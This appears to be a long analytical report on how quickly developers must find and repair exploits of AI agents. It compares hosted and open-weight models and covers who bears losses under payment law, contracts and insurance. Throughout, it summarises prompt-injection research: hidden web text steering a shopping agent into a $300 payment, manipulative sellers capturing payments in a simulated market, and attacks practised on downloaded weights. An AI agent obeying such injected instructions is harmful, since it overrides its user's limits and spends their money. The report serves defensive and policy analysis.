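At 10,000 episodes a day, doubling the chance of a usable report would save $1,500, as much as finishing the fix 72 minutes earlier. A temporary filter can therefore be valuable. If the developer blocked 90% of the exploitation within two hours and needed the rest of the fortnight for a proper repair, the loss during the fix would fall from $420,000 to about $44,000, not counting the cost of harmless requests blocked by mistake.

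The formula also gives a deadline for making an exploit unprofitable. Suppose the exploiter spent $50,000 creating the exploit and keeps everything the users lose. To make the exploiter lose money at 10,000 episodes a day, the developer would have to finish the repair within about 38 hours of the first usable report. An exploit that cost less than $3,000 would on average pay for itself before that report arrived, so no repair could be fast enough. The developer would have to detect these exploits after fewer victims, or find them before anyone used them.

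Long before there were AI agents, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that thousands of computers running the same program share the work of watching for faults. Watching the whole program slowed it about 30-fold, so each computer would watch only a small part and alert the others when it found a fault. In tests with the Apache web server, 15 computers could cover the whole program if each ran 73% slower, and nearly 16,000 could cover it if each ran only 6% slower.

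In Locasto and colleagues' analysis, the chance of catching a new fault when it strikes equals the average share of the program that each computer watches. If each one watches 1%, about 100 computers will fail before one catches the fault, whether the community has a thousand members or a million. A larger community can spread the monitoring over more computers, but this does not reduce the number of early victims. Locasto and colleagues could still hope to protect everyone "at the cost of a few failed members" because their software was meant to respond automatically once it detected a fault. An automatic response would make F in the formula above close to zero.

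Repairs that people have to develop take much longer. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in research on software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to software companies and gives the companies 120 days to fix them. For the flaws that companies fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. AI tools had made no noticeable difference to this time. Companies may be working to the deadline, so these figures don't show how fast they could fix flaws. But if an exploit of an AI agent took 100 days to repair, the loss over that time would be $3 million in the 10,000-episode case.

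AI companies have been somewhat faster in at least one case. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack on language models, which infers private information from by-products of a system's operation. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix it, and several had not replied by November. For users of these providers, μ was zero, so no discovery rate could satisfy the deterrence condition.

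### Exploiters who multiply

The fleet formula assumes that the number of exploited episodes per day stays constant during the fix, but other exploiters may copy a trick that works. Suppose exploitation starts at 100 episodes a day when the first usable report arrives and doubles every three days. A 14-day fix would then cost users about $32,000 instead of $4,200, and a 7-day fix would cost them about $5,000.

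*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of growth. Each active attacker attracts others and leaves after using the exploit. The defender must discover each flaw, which then waits in a queue until earlier repairs finish. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than the defender discovers flaws and more slowly than it clears them from the queue.

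This condition is stricter than the one in Majumdar and Chavan's model, where only the product of the two rates matters, so very fast repair can make up for fairly slow discovery. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, the slower rate determines whether the average stays finite. The two conditions are not directly comparable, because discovery in the latter model also includes finding flaws that attackers are already using.

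In one example from Cosandal and colleagues, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, while the defender discovers flaws at 0.25 and clears them from the queue at 0.20. There are then about 34 attacks per flaw on average. The researchers then suppose that AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. The defender's clearing rate more than doubles, to 1.20, because new flaws arrive no faster than before, but its discovery rate rises only to 0.50. Attackers attract others twice as fast and leave no sooner, so their growth rate rises to 0.55. This exceeds the discovery rate, so the average number of attacks per flaw becomes infinite.

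The average is infinite because attackers multiply so quickly on the few flaws that stay open unusually long, not because every flaw leads to endless attacks. Real fleets have a limited number of users, and attackers may lose interest in a trick over time. A second version of the model includes this loss of interest, and its average stays finite. Still, the example shows how AI tools could leave a developer worse off even if they help both sides equally.

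### Exploiters who get better, or wait

The exploiter's search skill, r, is unlikely to stay constant either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of harmful request. If exploiting a shopping agent became 40 times harder, θ in the earlier example would fall from 4 to 0.1, and the developer could deter exploiters with m and μ both at 0.5. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, which fits the idea that making exploitation harder can deter exploiters even when no defence is complete.

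AI can also make exploiters faster. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker took under four hours to first run its own code on a victim's system, and it compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

The deterrence condition also assumes that an exploiter earns the same amount each day until the repair. That was not true of the malicious LiteLLM package. PyPI's response corresponds to a repair rate of more than 9 per day, but the stolen passwords kept working afterwards. Fast repair deters exploiters much less when most of the gain comes in the first hour or continues after the repair.

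Some exploiters may also prefer to wait. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models an attacker who has one exploit and must decide when to use it, knowing that using it may lead the victim to discover it. If the stakes are always the same, as they are for someone stealing card details, the attacker should use the exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Waiting makes more sense when using the exploit is likely to expose it, when it would probably still work later if left unused, and when a rare target is worth far more than the rest.

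The stakes of a $3 scam are constant, so a developer can expect to see it early and often. The stakes vary for an exploit that works on any purchase if a few agents make very large ones. Quick repair after an incident makes such an exploit riskier to use, so it could encourage an exploiter to save it for a $50,000 purchase. Finding weaknesses before anyone uses them has the opposite effect in Axelrod and Iliev's model, because an exploit that may soon stop working is not worth saving.

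### Exploiters who cannot see the defence

In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the exploiter sees m and μ before it chooses its effort. A real exploiter has to guess them from experience or from what the developer publishes. Suppose a developer has raised its repair rate to 8, but the exploiter still believes it is 0.5. The exploiter will spend $375 on 75 units of effort and earn about $94 on average before the repair arrives. Both the exploiter and the users will keep losing money until the exploiter learns how fast repairs have become. A developer with fast repairs therefore has a reason to publish its repair times, even if it keeps the details of each repair secret.

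Exploiters can also act repeatedly, but the game gives each side only one move. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) criticises an earlier two-stage security game for this reason. An attacker who has watched the defender's previous actions could strike just before the defender changes its policy, and a stealthy attacker can persist for a long time. An exploiter who learned that a developer releases updates every second Tuesday could start a new scam on the Wednesday, 13 days before the next release.

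## What does the developer miss when model weights are public?

All these calculations assume that a repair reaches every copy soon after the developer finishes it. That is not true of an open-weight model, because the developer has no connection to downloaded copies and usually doesn't know who operates them.

### The loop for a downloaded model

The developer receives no episodes, so it learns of an incident only if an operator or an outsider reports it. All it sees is a count of downloads, which is a poor measure of how much the model is used. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) points out that a large deployment may count as one download, while automated software tests can download the same model repeatedly.

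Even when a failure is reported, the developer may be unable to reproduce it. Operators fine-tune models (train them further on their own data), compress them to fit cheaper hardware, and add their own instructions and harness. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily internet scans for publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for open models. The scans found 26,087 different model names, though two names can refer to the same weights. Companies that host open models for others also configure them differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes differences in compression, context length and safety filters between services that offer a model under the same name.

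The developer also loses its quickest fixes. It can't block a website or change a permission on someone else's computer, so it has to retrain the model and publish a new release, or recommend a filter and hope operators add it. The new release doesn't fix the fine-tuned versions others built on the old one. Exploiters can also download the new release, which gives them even more to work with than the rules the attacker read in the CAITLYN experiment.

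Finally, nobody has to install the new release. Xu and colleagues measured how often operators installed security fixes for Ollama itself. For each of five flaws, they tracked the servers still running a version from before the fix. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these servers had upgraded. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared from the scans, and the rest still ran an old version. For one flaw, the share of all servers with an outdated version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, but mainly because new servers replaced old ones. For another, which let attackers run their own code on a server, the share rose from 7.9% to 9.3%.

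These fixes were to hosting software, not model weights, and operators who leave a server open to the internet are probably more careless than most. The researchers also identified servers by internet address, so they would have counted an operator who upgraded and changed address as having disappeared. But replacing a model is a bigger step than updating Ollama, because a new model can change everything the agent does.

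The share fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, so it halved about every six months. Suppose old copies of an open-weight model disappear at that rate, and an exploit is taking $3 in each of 10,000 episodes a day when the developer releases a repair. Users would lose nearly $8 million after the release, whereas the hosted model's users in the earlier example lost $420,000 during the fix and nothing afterwards.

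### Practising in private

When model weights are public, the developer can miss an exploiter's failed attempts, because the exploiter can download the weights, test as many exploits as they like in private, and use only one that works. Failed attempts on a hosted agent leave records that the developer can examine, unless a zero-retention contract prevents it. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, an exploiter would need about 200 attempts on average to succeed once, and making them on a hosted agent would give Anthropic many chances to notice.

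The exploiter has an exact copy of the public weights but may not know what instructions, harness or fine-tuning a particular operator has added, so some exploits that work on the private copy will fail against the deployed agent.

Cheap practice makes deterrence much harder in Majumdar and Chavan's model. If a unit of effort cost 50 cents instead of $5, θ in the earlier example would rise from 4 to 40. With θ at 40, if operators took a year on average to install a repair, the developer would have to find each weakness within about six seconds of its appearance to deter the exploiter.

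Exploits may also carry over to other models. After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against 15 models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which may have inflated these rates.

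*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found the same asymmetry. An injection that hijacked GPT-5 on a task also hijacked other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that hijacked the open-weight DeepSeek-R1.

Public weights also let attackers use software that improves the text of an injection using the model's internal calculations, which they cannot do with a hosted model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that attacks optimised this way on open models did not transfer to frontier models, but leaves open whether they will as open models become more capable.

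So far, exploits developed against an open model mainly endanger other copies of that model and other weak models. Exploits developed against strong closed models spread more easily to other models. Even after the developer fixes the closed model, exploiters can still use them against downloaded models that nobody has fixed.

### How long old versions stay in use

No published study appears to have measured how long operators keep running an open-weight model after its successor comes out. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the time a model's use stays above half its peak, but applies it to scientific research. Download records don't help much, because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, gives only a running total. For *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), researchers had to record the totals daily to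 track changes.

The partial evidence suggests that some old versions last well over a year. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 that July. On an average day in the year to February 2026, Xu and colleagues found about 1,400 servers that still offered the standard version of Llama 3. Some of these servers may have had the model installed without using it.

Li and colleagues studied requests to hosted open models in the last quarter of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together received 32% of the requests in their published sample, compared with about 25% for the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen2.5-72B also remained in use, although its developer, Alibaba, had released Qwen3 in April. The researchers suggest that companies keep a version because they have already tested it and adapted their prompts to it. They caution that measuring how quickly users switch would require following the same users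 across releases.

Some users do leave quickly. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to a reported zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most-used open models, so the zero means that Meta's models had dropped out of the top ten. Switching is also easier on OpenRouter, where it can just mean changing the model's name in a request, than on an operator's own computers.

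### Open and closed models in a simulated market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* tested open and closed models against the same manipulative sellers. Each customer's agent received a request, such as crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, with instructions to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. The agent could search for businesses, message their agents, receive offers and pay. A second market was for building contractors' services.

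The researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones. Three used psychological tactics: fake awards, invented reviews and customer numbers, and claims that rivals' food was contaminated. The other two were prompt injections, a basic one containing an instruction to always choose this business and a strong one imitating an emergency alert about its competitors. The researchers ran each test five times and counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

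| Model | Weights | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | Small, except for the strong injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Closed | Large, with injections often capturing every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Open | Large, including from fake awards and popularity claims |
| Qwen3-4B | Open | Large, including from fake awards and popularity claims |
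| Qwen3-14B | Open | Unclear, because it rarely managed to pay anyone |

The open models did worse as a group, but this doesn't show that openness was the cause. All three were small (4 to 20 billion parameters) and were also trained differently from the closed models. GPT-4o, a closed model, was also easy to manipulate, and in the restaurant market without manipulation it got worse results for its customers than the open GPT-OSS-20b did. Results in other tests were also mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, was the easiest of 13 models to attack in the prompt-injection competition, and two of the four models that paid for the fake licence in Zscaler's test were closed.

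The experiment also left out the conditions under which openness should matter most. The sellers did not practise on a private copy or adapt their tactics to each model, and nobody repaired the agents between runs. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would have to run the same model both as a hosted fleet with repairs and as downloaded copies without them, against exploiters who adapt.

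### Who else can repair the copies?

An operator with its own copy of the model can add a filter or fine-tune the model on the day it discovers an exploit, whereas Microsoft's customers depended on Microsoft, which took five months to fix EchoLeak. But each operator sees only its own incidents. In the earlier fleet example, users lost about $3,000 on average before the first usable report. If 1,000 operators each have to discover the exploit independently, their users lose about $3 million in total before those first reports. Operators could reduce that total to about $3,000 by sharing their reports immediately.

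Variety also offers some protection. An exploit that works on only a quarter of the copies earns a quarter as much, which also cuts θ to a quarter. The competition organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, so models differ in their weaknesses. It is less clear how much open models differ from each other. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of the new fine-tuned and adapted versions in February 2026 were based on Qwen models. If fine-tuning leaves most of a model's weaknesses in place, thousands of these versions may share them. Exploiters can also download several models and keep only the exploits that work on all of them.

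Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can observe traffic from many customers, filter it and withdraw an old version, much as the developer of a closed model can. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* announced that requests for OpenAI's two open-weight models would fail after 1 May. DigitalOcean typically supports the latest two or three stable versions of a model and gives 14 days' notice before it retires one. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open models from people who had downloaded them.

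When several companies host the same model, the evidence is split between them. In Li and colleagues' sample, 23 of 29 hosting companies offered DeepSeek-V3 and R1, so each saw only part of the traffic. Customers who want to keep an old version can also move to another host or download the weights.

Operators can update the harness and its filters without changing the model. This avoids the risk that a new model behaves differently, and one filter can protect several models. But an update only helps if operators install it, and the servers in Xu and colleagues' study show how badly operators can fail to do so. The malicious LiteLLM release spread quickly because so many installations fetched the latest version. Repairs would probably spread much faster too if harnesses installed security updates by default.

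### Old versions of closed models

A milder form of this problem occurs with closed models when companies delay switching to a retrained version. They often stay on a fixed version, called a pinned version or snapshot, so that the model's behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly.

Some snapshots remain available for years. OpenAI's list of model retirements, *Deprecations*, scheduled the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026, more than three years after its release. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is due to remain available until 14 January 2027.

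OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. It can act faster for safety or legal reasons. It gave three months' notice for the GPT-4o version, without stating why. Some customers can pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It told customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, about 14 months after the model's release. Models that Anthropic labels "legacy" stay available but receive no more updates. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, which set their own for the Claude models they offer.

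A company can avoid the delay by using a model name that always points to a recent version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 November 2026 the company pointed one such name, "chat-latest", to the newest model in ChatGPT. But OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for products, so customers who follow that advice won't get these updates automatically.

The developer still has much more control over a pinned version than over a downloaded one. With a pinned version, the developer can usually observe the traffic, put a new filter in front of the old model and, in an emergency, shut the model down. When OpenAI retires a model, customers' fine-tuned versions of it stop working too, whereas an operator can run a fine-tuned copy of an open model for as long as it wants.

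## Who bears the losses before the repair arrives?

A repair protects future users, but it doesn't return money to people who have already lost it. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan note that an incident report follows an actual failure, so their guarantee of eventual protection doesn't cover the initial harm.

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a computer part that costs no more than $150. Hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into paying $300 for a worthless software licence, and the exploiter disappears. The user will bear the $300 loss unless a payment company, the business that deployed the agent, the developer or an insurer covers it.

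### When is an agent's payment unauthorised?

The user will probably ask their bank first. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The payment may not count as unauthorised, but if it does, a consumer who reports it promptly usually loses at most $50 under either regulation, so the bank or the seller would bear at least $250 of this loss.

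Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a copy of an older version of the official commentary on Regulation E, covers the case of a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker a card and permission to use it. If that person exceeds the permission, the consumer is fully liable for the payments until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make them. An agent that buys a licence nobody wanted seems rather similar to a person who exceeds their permission. But the commentary treats a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card from the consumer through fraud or robbery.

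The outcome may therefore depend on what the exploiter got the agent to do. If the agent revealed the card number and the exploiter then charged the card, the user has a good claim. If the agent made the payment itself, the bank can respond that the user gave the agent access. National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* reads the underlying statute the same way for third parties in general.

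A lawyer for the user could reply that the commentary is about people, and that a hijacked agent is working for the exploiter. Regulators have not yet applied these definitions to AI agents, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a company that helps sellers fight payment disputes. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a note to banks from the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may have to cover agents' mistakes, partly because Regulation E also makes them responsible for "incorrect" transfers. That provision seems a weak basis for a refund here, because the bank sent what the agent told it to.

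A bad bargain is even harder to reverse. Even if a seller talks the agent into paying $300 for a part that other shops sell for $250, the user still authorised a purchase and received the part.

The user could also try to cancel the contract with the seller. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), and its section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made when dealing with another party's automated system. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. But the rule applies only if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. Most online shops show a confirmation page, and an agent can click through it as easily as a person. The section was also written for a human who mistypes an order and doesn't address a mistake by the buyer's own agent. Fraud law would let the user cancel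 the fake licence anyway, but that is little help when the seller has vanished.

### What the card networks cover

Card networks' rules on chargebacks, or payment reversals, can protect users more than the law requires. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, Visa's rulebook has expressly covered purchases by agents since April 2026. Mastercard's public processing rules do not mention agents.

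Visa's October 2026 rules, as Chargeflow summarises them, make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. They also require the agent to buy only within criteria the cardholder has set. An agent that buys a $300 licence when the cardholder set a $150 limit for a computer part clearly breaks the second rule, but Visa doesn't explain how a bank should weigh it against the first. Visa has set no special procedure for such disputes, so the ordinary dispute rules still apply, and the default result depends on how the agent paid.

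| Payment and complaint | Who bears the loss by default |
|---|---|
| Agent pays through a card network's agent programme, and the user claims fraud | Usually the bank that issued the card |
| Agent enters card details at an ordinary checkout, and the user claims fraud | The seller |
| User accepts that the agent made the purchase, but complains about the item, quantity or price | The seller, unless it can show that the order matched the user's instructions and the listing |
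| Agent pays in cryptocurrency | The user, because there is no chargeback |

A chargeback works best when the seller is the exploiter, because it takes back the exploiter's gain. If the seller has already emptied its account, the company that processes its card payments bears the loss, so that company has a reason to check the sellers it serves. But an exploiter could also earn a commission for steering agents to an honest shop, which could then lose the sale to a chargeback. The fake licence in Zscaler's study could be bought by card or with cryptocurrency, so the agent's choice of payment method could decide whether its user had any chance of a refund.

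A user's instructions can also be too loose to support a complaint. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* retells a law firm's example in which an agent follows every instruction and books a flight on the right route and within budget. The ticket is useless because the passenger has only a one-hour connection in which to clear customs and recheck bags.

In April 2026, American Express announced purchase protection for cardholders whose registered agents buy the wrong thing, though Fortune (2026) reported that few people yet used agents to shop. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions for this future protection. The agent must send American Express a record of what the cardholder approved, the purchase must differ from that record, and the cardholder must first try to return the item. American Express may refuse a claim if the request was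 subjective, such as one for the "best" product. If the conditions are met, it would refund the whole $300 and other reasonable charges that the mistake caused.

The $150 limit would make this a strong claim, but a user who had asked for "a really good licence" might get nothing. The protection would also do little about bad bargains, because an agent that overpays but stays within its budget hasn't departed from its instructions.

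### Approving each purchase

Asking the user to approve every purchase can prevent the loss. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for some US subscribers. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user sees the items and the total before each purchase and approves it with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The agent never receives the real card number, so a hijacker can't make the agent reveal it.

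Most users would reject a $300 licence if they had asked for a computer part. They may be less careful with a plausible item at a slightly inflated price, and approving it makes a later complaint harder. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. That record helps the user if the order differs from it and the seller if the order matches. OpenAI's terms for the wallet, as Chargeflow describes them, leave refunds and chargebacks to others unless the law requires OpenAI to pay.

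OpenAI expects that users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, time or type of product. A user with a $500 monthly limit might then discover the $300 payment only on their card statement. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports that it is largely unresolved how sellers, banks and agent companies should split the loss in anything beyond plain fraud. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists liability among the things that still have to evolve.

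### The business that deployed the agent

The user may have reached the agent through another business, such as a travel company that built a booking agent on a developer's model. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, suggests that such a business can't simply blame the software.

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to refund him. Before a tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline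 had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and nobody had tricked the chatbot. Moffatt lost money because he relied on fare information from Air Canada's own chatbot. A user whose booking agent paid a scammer would need a different argument, for instance that the travel company carelessly let the agent make large payments after reading unknown websites. That argument would be stronger if the company had ignored earlier incidents.

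A business that uses an agent for its own purchases has less protection than a consumer, because Regulation E covers only accounts held for personal or household purposes. The business would probably have to bear the $300 loss unless its card company or its contract with the developer helped.

### What developers' contracts promise

Developers have used contracts to limit what they might owe. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside Europe, provide the service "as is" and exclude liability for indirect losses. They limit OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

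A user of the free service could therefore recover at most $100 of the $300. A subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and one who had paid $200 a month could recover the full $300. To recover anything, a user would first have to show that OpenAI was legally responsible. Some states and countries don't allow all of these restrictions.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI also added a section to its service terms on "dots", agents that act for ChatGPT users. According to *OpenAI Service Terms* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, users must give these agents clear instructions, set suitable limits and monitor what they do. Users are also liable for the transactions their agents make. If an arbitrator applied that liability term literally, the user would bear the loss even if an exploiter had overridden the user's instructions.

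Business customers face similar limits. They can recover at most what they paid OpenAI in the past year, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Anthropic's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, exclude indirect and consequential damages for both sides, including lost profits. Google also limits its total liability to users of AI Studio, its service for building with its models. So a travel company could owe refunds to thousands of customers and recover only the fees it paid the developer.

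When losses are small, the procedure for disputes may matter more than the limit on liability. OpenAI requires most users to take disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They can use a small-claims court instead, but can't join a class action. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles them in batches of up to 50. Hardly anybody would go through this to recover $3, so a $3 scam could reach thousands of users without producing a single claim.

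There appears to be no public record of a developer reimbursing a user for a payment that an exploiter tricked the developer's agent into making. Developers may have done so privately. OpenAI's *Report Fraudulent ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* explains how to request a refund, but it covers only charges for OpenAI's own services.

### European product liability

The European Union's new directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, lets a person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems that run on the developer's servers, as a product.

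It would not cover the $300, however, because purely financial loss doesn't qualify. The directive compensates people for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. If the same hidden text made the agent delete the user's family photos, the user might have a claim for the photos but not for the licence.

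For damage it does cover, the directive gives developers a reason to repair quickly. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, while the product was still within the manufacturer's control. So a developer could be liable if it knows of an exploit and leaves a hosted agent unrepaired, but not merely because a user fails to install an update it has published.

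The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a filter for agents is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the filter into a product it sells can be liable for the filter's defects. A company that releases an open-weight model as part of its business can't count on the exemption.

National contract and negligence law still governs claims for purely financial loss, and the user usually has to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 that would have made fault easier for victims of AI systems to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

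### Insurance

Insurers have begun to cover losses from AI errors, mainly for businesses. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London were offering a policy from the start-up Armilla. It pays a company's damages and legal costs if a customer or other third party sues over a badly performing AI tool, but only if the tool performed worse than the insurer originally expected. The policy would therefore not cover an agent that has always followed 1 in 100 hidden instructions, but it might cover one that new exploits had made much less reliable.

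Other insurers are trying to avoid these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely have covered a loss like the licence even without the exclusions.

A single $300 loss would also fall below the deductible, the part of a loss that the business pays itself, on almost any business policy. When an exploit works on a whole fleet of agents, coverage can depend on how the policy counts events. Suppose a company with a $10,000 deductible per event has to refund $300 to each of 10,000 customers. The insurer pays $2.99 million, up to the policy's limit, if the policy counts the exploit as one event, but nothing if it counts each refund as a separate event.

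Insurers find agents difficult to cover because businesses that use the same model can all suffer the same exploit before the developer repairs it. Burglary is easier to insure, since shops are seldom all burgled in the same week. An insurer could set a low limit on payouts, but the businesses would then have little cover for the incidents they can least afford.

### What developers lose by waiting

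The developer is usually the only party that can repair the model for everyone, no matter who bears the losses. If the developer bears little of them, it has less reason to spend money on finding and repairing weaknesses.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* makes it possible to calculate how much less. In this model an exploiter gives up once the developer's discovery and repair rates are high enough when multiplied together. Majumdar and Chavan hold the repair rate fixed and ask how much discovery the developer should buy. Each increase in discovery prevents less loss than the one before, so the developer will go all the way to deterrence only if the last increase is still worth its price. That is the case when one unit of discovery costs no more than

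Lc/(2vr),

where L is the developer's loss per day of exploitation, c the exploiter's cost per unit of effort, v its daily earnings and r its search skill.

With the earlier values (v = $1,000, r = 0.02 and c = $5) and a loss of $2,000 a day, the limit is $250. If the developer bears only 10% of the loss, L falls to $200 a day and the limit to $25. The table shows what each developer would buy if it starts with a discovery rate of 0.5 a day and repair takes two days on average. Deterrence then requires a discovery rate of 8 a day.

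| Price of one unit of discovery | Discovery rate if the developer bears all losses | Discovery rate if it bears 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 8 (exploiter gives up) | 8 (exploiter gives up) |
| $50 | 8 (exploiter gives up) | 2 (exploiter gets in first 50% of the time) |
| $200 | 8 (exploiter gives up) | 0.5 (exploiter gets in first 75% of the time) |
| $400 | 3.1 (exploiter gets in first 38% of the time) | 0.5 (exploiter gets in first 75% of the time) |

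At $200 a unit, deterrence costs $1,500 and prevents an expected loss of $3,000. For a developer that bears 10% of the loss, it would reduce its own expected loss by only $300, so the developer buys nothing and other people can expect to lose $2,700. The last row shows that even a developer that bears every loss will tolerate some exploitation if discovery is expensive enough.

These examples assume that victims lose twice as much as the exploiter gains, perhaps because they also spend time sorting out the problem. If the two amounts are equal, L and v cancel and the limit becomes c/(2r), or $125 here, however much money is at stake. A larger prize makes deterrence more valuable to the developer but also harder to achieve. The developer's share of the loss doesn't cancel, so a developer that bears 10% of the loss would still stop at a tenth of the limit.

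A developer that bears only part of the loss also has less reason to repair quickly. In the earlier fleet example, exploiters took $3 from users in each of 10,000 episodes a day, so finishing a repair one day sooner would prevent $30,000 in losses. A developer that bears 10% of the loss would save only $3,000, so it would not pay $5,000 to finish a day sooner.

### Should developers pay more of the losses?

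The argument for developer liability follows from these figures. Lawyers often want to place a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. When every copy of an agent shares a weakness, that is probably the developer, which can repair it once, whereas each user would have to watch for it separately. If the developer had to refund every victim it could identify, it would also bear the combined cost of the $3 losses that nobody finds worth claiming.

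One objection is that users who know the developer will refund any mistake have little reason to set a spending limit or read an approval screen. British payment law deals with a similar problem. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost. A similar rule for agents would keep users somewhat careful, but a £100 deduction would leave anyone who lost only $3 without a refund. Chargeflow reports that the British government has consulted on payments by AI agents but had not responded to the results by mid-November 2026.

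A stronger objection is that deployers control permissions. A model's developer can't stop a travel company from giving its agent an unlimited payment card, yet a $150 spending limit would have stopped the payment in this example whatever the model did. It would make sense for deployers to pay when they grant reckless permissions, and for developers to pay when they leave a known weakness in the model. Many incidents will involve both, so courts would have to divide the loss, which for a $300 payment could easily cost more than the payment itself.

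Developers can also point out that they already lose revenue when exploited users leave. That penalizes spectacular failures, and American Express evidently thinks that protection against agents' mistakes will attract customers. But the penalty is weak when users don't notice their losses, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, because they have no reason to switch. A business that has built its product around one model may also find it expensive to switch.

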